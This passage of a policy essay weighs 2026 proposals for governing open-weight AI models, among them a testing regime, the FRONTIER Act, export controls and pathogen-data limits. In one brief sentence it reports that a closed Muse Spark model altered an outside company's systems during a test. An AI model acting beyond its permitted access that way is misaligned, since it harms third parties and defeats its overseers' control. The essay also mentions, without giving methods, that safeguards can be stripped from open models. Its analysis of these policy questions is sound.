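The industry letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but favours basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on an assumption that closed models are safer. This sounds like the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted evidence of marginal risk before governments imposed heavy costs on open developers.

But the signatories do not explain in the letter what they mean by a demonstrated harm. They could mean added risk shown before anyone is hurt, as it would be if a controlled trial found that a model tripled beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task. They could also mean harm that has already happened, which would be a much stricter standard than the critics'. That standard would be useful for scams, which happen often enough to count, but it could justify action against a pandemic only after the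 pandemic had begun.

They also say that open models "broaden defensive capability", but cite no research for this. They could have strengthened their case with the American and British governments' assessment of Kimi K3, published the day before, which found the model well behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate its break-in also supports them, although one incident cannot show whether defenders benefit more than attackers.

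Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he feared that capable models might be used to turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly, with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He gave no measurements to support this fear. The critics have disputed since 2023 that the materials are widely available, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not test this because it gave participants everything they needed.

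Pre-release testing can answer only some of the questions he said it should. A test can show whether a model gives good advice about a virus, or whether beginners succeed more often with its help. No test of the model can show how quickly a country can manufacture and distribute a vaccine, because that depends on factories, regulators and stockpiles. Anyone comparing attackers' gains with defenders' therefore also needs evidence about the defences, as the framework by Kapoor and colleagues requires.

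The administration's complaint about distillation doesn't bear directly on misuse, because whether a model was distilled from another doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. Distillation would matter to the misuse argument if it gave open models dangerous abilities sooner. Anthropic claimed in September that it does, without publishing test scores.

Advocates of tougher measures had more data on safeguards. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The tests are a good comparison of refusals, but they do not show that the answers worked or that a criminal could not have found the same help elsewhere.

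The article also cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write seriously flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. This finding concerns harm to the model's users and would be a good reason for a bank to avoid the model, but it is not evidence that someone could use the model to attack others.

### What academics proposed

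In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. But he wants the government to assess open and closed models alike and ban any that fail. He points out that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 even though an earlier closed version had altered an outside company's systems during a test. He argues that a decision to publish a model's weights should not excuse it from testing.

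He considers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. He answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed model's developer can ban people it catches and add new filters, which weakens his answer. A better answer is to test the version an attacker would make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

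As evidence of danger, MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an unlocked Chinese model how to make a virus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct or whether it provided anything a web search would not. This was also the main weakness of the MIT class exercise three years earlier. But his proposal does not depend on this example, since a government can require a test without first proving that the model is dangerous.

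*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a February report on open-weight governance, goes further in asking developers to show that a model is safe. It proposes several levels of openness, with each model's level set by a rigorous risk assessment. The industry letter would instead require critics of openness to demonstrate harm. Neither rule is workable without an agreed risk threshold, because no trial can show that a model adds no risk.

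Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania predicted to AFP in July that if governments consider models like Anthropic's Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either (Dawn, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*). China's draft export rules three months later are consistent with this prediction, although China may have had other motives for them.

### What each measure would need to show

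The proposals of 2026 address different links in the misuse argument, and some do not address it at all.

| Measure | Link it addresses | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American firms using Chinese models | None directly | That the models endanger the firms or make the country dependent |
| Ban on hosting models that fail a test | A person gains ability | That the model adds ability, and that attackers rely on the hosts covered |
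| Export controls on chips and computing | The model has dangerous knowledge | That less computing delays dangerous abilities |
| Mandatory testing of open and closed models | Knowledge and removal of safeguards; ability too, if people take part | Reason to suspect danger, and a test that measures it |
| FRONTIER Act | The same links, with public information as the baseline | That assessors can tell what the model adds |
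| Limits on pathogen data | The model has dangerous knowledge | That the data matter and are hard to get elsewhere |

A ban on use is the restriction least suited to addressing fears about terrorism, for the reason Amodei gave. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on economic grounds, arguing that high tariffs on Chinese electric cars raised prices for Americans. Evidence of hidden flaws or growing dependence could still support a ban, but uplift trials would not help settle that argument.

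MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail their tests is more relevant because it would also apply to cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. Critics usually reply that attackers would download the weights elsewhere, but downloading them may not be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3. Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many amateurs would therefore need to rent computers, and American companies could refuse to serve them. Foreign companies might still serve them, and a smaller model with similar abilities would reduce the need to rent.

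Export controls on published weights are harder to defend. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it puzzling to apply export controls to something Americans import. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, because developers need it before they have weights to publish.

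If the November rules slow Chinese developers, defenders will have longer to prepare before open models match the best closed ones, which would help if those models are dangerous. But the rules also apply to Chinese developers' harmless models, and they do nothing about American open models. The delays reported so far show that the rules may affect release dates, but they don't show that the rules reduce anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

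### Can testing replace a ban?

Amodei thought there was close to a consensus for mandatory testing, but this leaves open what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy would ban the model, while Amodei's statement does not specify a consequence. If failure prevents publication, a testing law is also a conditional ban on release, and the critics' earlier questions apply to where the threshold for failure is set. A regulator that failed every open model with good biology scores would ban many that add nothing to what a search engine provides.

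Governments can do at least some testing quickly. The American and British institutes published their cyber assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model, before its weights were out. This was possible only because Moonshot first offered the model without its weights, so a testing law might need to require such a gap. The assessment also used automated cyber tasks, which need no human participants, whereas a laboratory trial with beginners would take months.

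*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former official, says the American testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. It proposes giving CAISI about $60 million a year and having it publish regular evaluations. Restrictions could follow, but the paper warns that a ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments". That argument is close to the critics', although the paper also favours weakening China's AI developers.

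### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal for assessing models is the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by giving someone help that is "not publicly available" with a weapon. The bill excludes public information in nearly the same words as California's SB 53, and neither counts other AI models as a public source.

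The bill would not prohibit open release. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change in how the developer offers the model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model like Kimi K3 through its own service would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. This makes sense because releasing the weights removes monitoring and other safeguards that an earlier assessment may have relied on.

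The duties depend heavily on the developer's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer must write a risk framework and undergo annual audits only if it has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending face continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. A smaller company that trained a powerful model cheaply would face much lighter duties, even if its model were just as dangerous and free to download.

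For the largest companies, the outside assessors would judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible test, but the assessors would need to roughly estimate how much the model raises the chance of an attack. Under the bill, they would submit their benchmarks and methods to a new official in the Commerce Department, and later regulations would set the minimum requirements. Those regulations could require comparing people who use the model with people who have no model, or they could accept a benchmark score without that comparison.

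If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its deployment for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a final one. A suspension could end access to a closed model within hours, but with an open model it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies, and people who already had the weights could keep using them. To prevent that, the secretary would have to act before release, when there is the least evidence of misuse.

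*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package including the bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

### Limiting the data

In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in the journal *Science* to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The limits would apply before training, so they could affect open and closed models equally, and developers could still publish their weights. They could also affect developers in other countries if those developers had no other source for the data.

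The evidence for limiting access to training data can be unusually direct, because researchers can train models with and without the data, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins. Anyone who had the missing sequences could easily undo their filter. Limiting access to those sequences would make this harder, which a single developer cannot do by filtering its own training data.

The proposal has two main weaknesses. It would mainly affect future data, since most of the relevant sequences are already public, and it would affect specialised biological models more than chatbots, which can learn laboratory methods from ordinary papers. Supporters would need to show that the restricted data add something an attacker could use, and that restricting them is worth making vaccine researchers apply for access.

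### Did the critics change the debate?

American officials could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so they discussed limits on use, hosting and computing instead. When they created a testing programme, they left open models out of it. These events offer little support for the claim that the critics moved policymakers from banning releases to testing models.

The critics' ideas appear most clearly in the FRONTIER Act's use of public information as a baseline and in the arguments of people who wanted tests before restrictions. Both may have had other sources, since the bill's wording closely follows SB 53 and Amodei said he had supported testing for years. The industry letter asks that harms be demonstrated but does not cite the researchers who had explained how to look for them.

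Trade and competition explain more of what the government did than fear of misuse does. An attacker can download a capable open model from either Meta or Moonshot, so officials who mainly feared misuse would have had as much reason to worry about one as the other. But they considered measures against Chinese models while encouraging American ones. The complaints about distillation, the proposed disclosure rule and the House committees' call for an American alternative fit that pattern. MacCarthy attributes the decision to exempt open models from review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

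Competition only partly explains why officials exempted open models. In June, the same administration had restricted Anthropic's closed models on security grounds, despite the considerable harm to a leading American company, so it was willing to act against models it considered dangerous. Kimi K3's weaker results on cyberattacks may have made similar action seem less urgent, but no one has shown that officials relied on those results.
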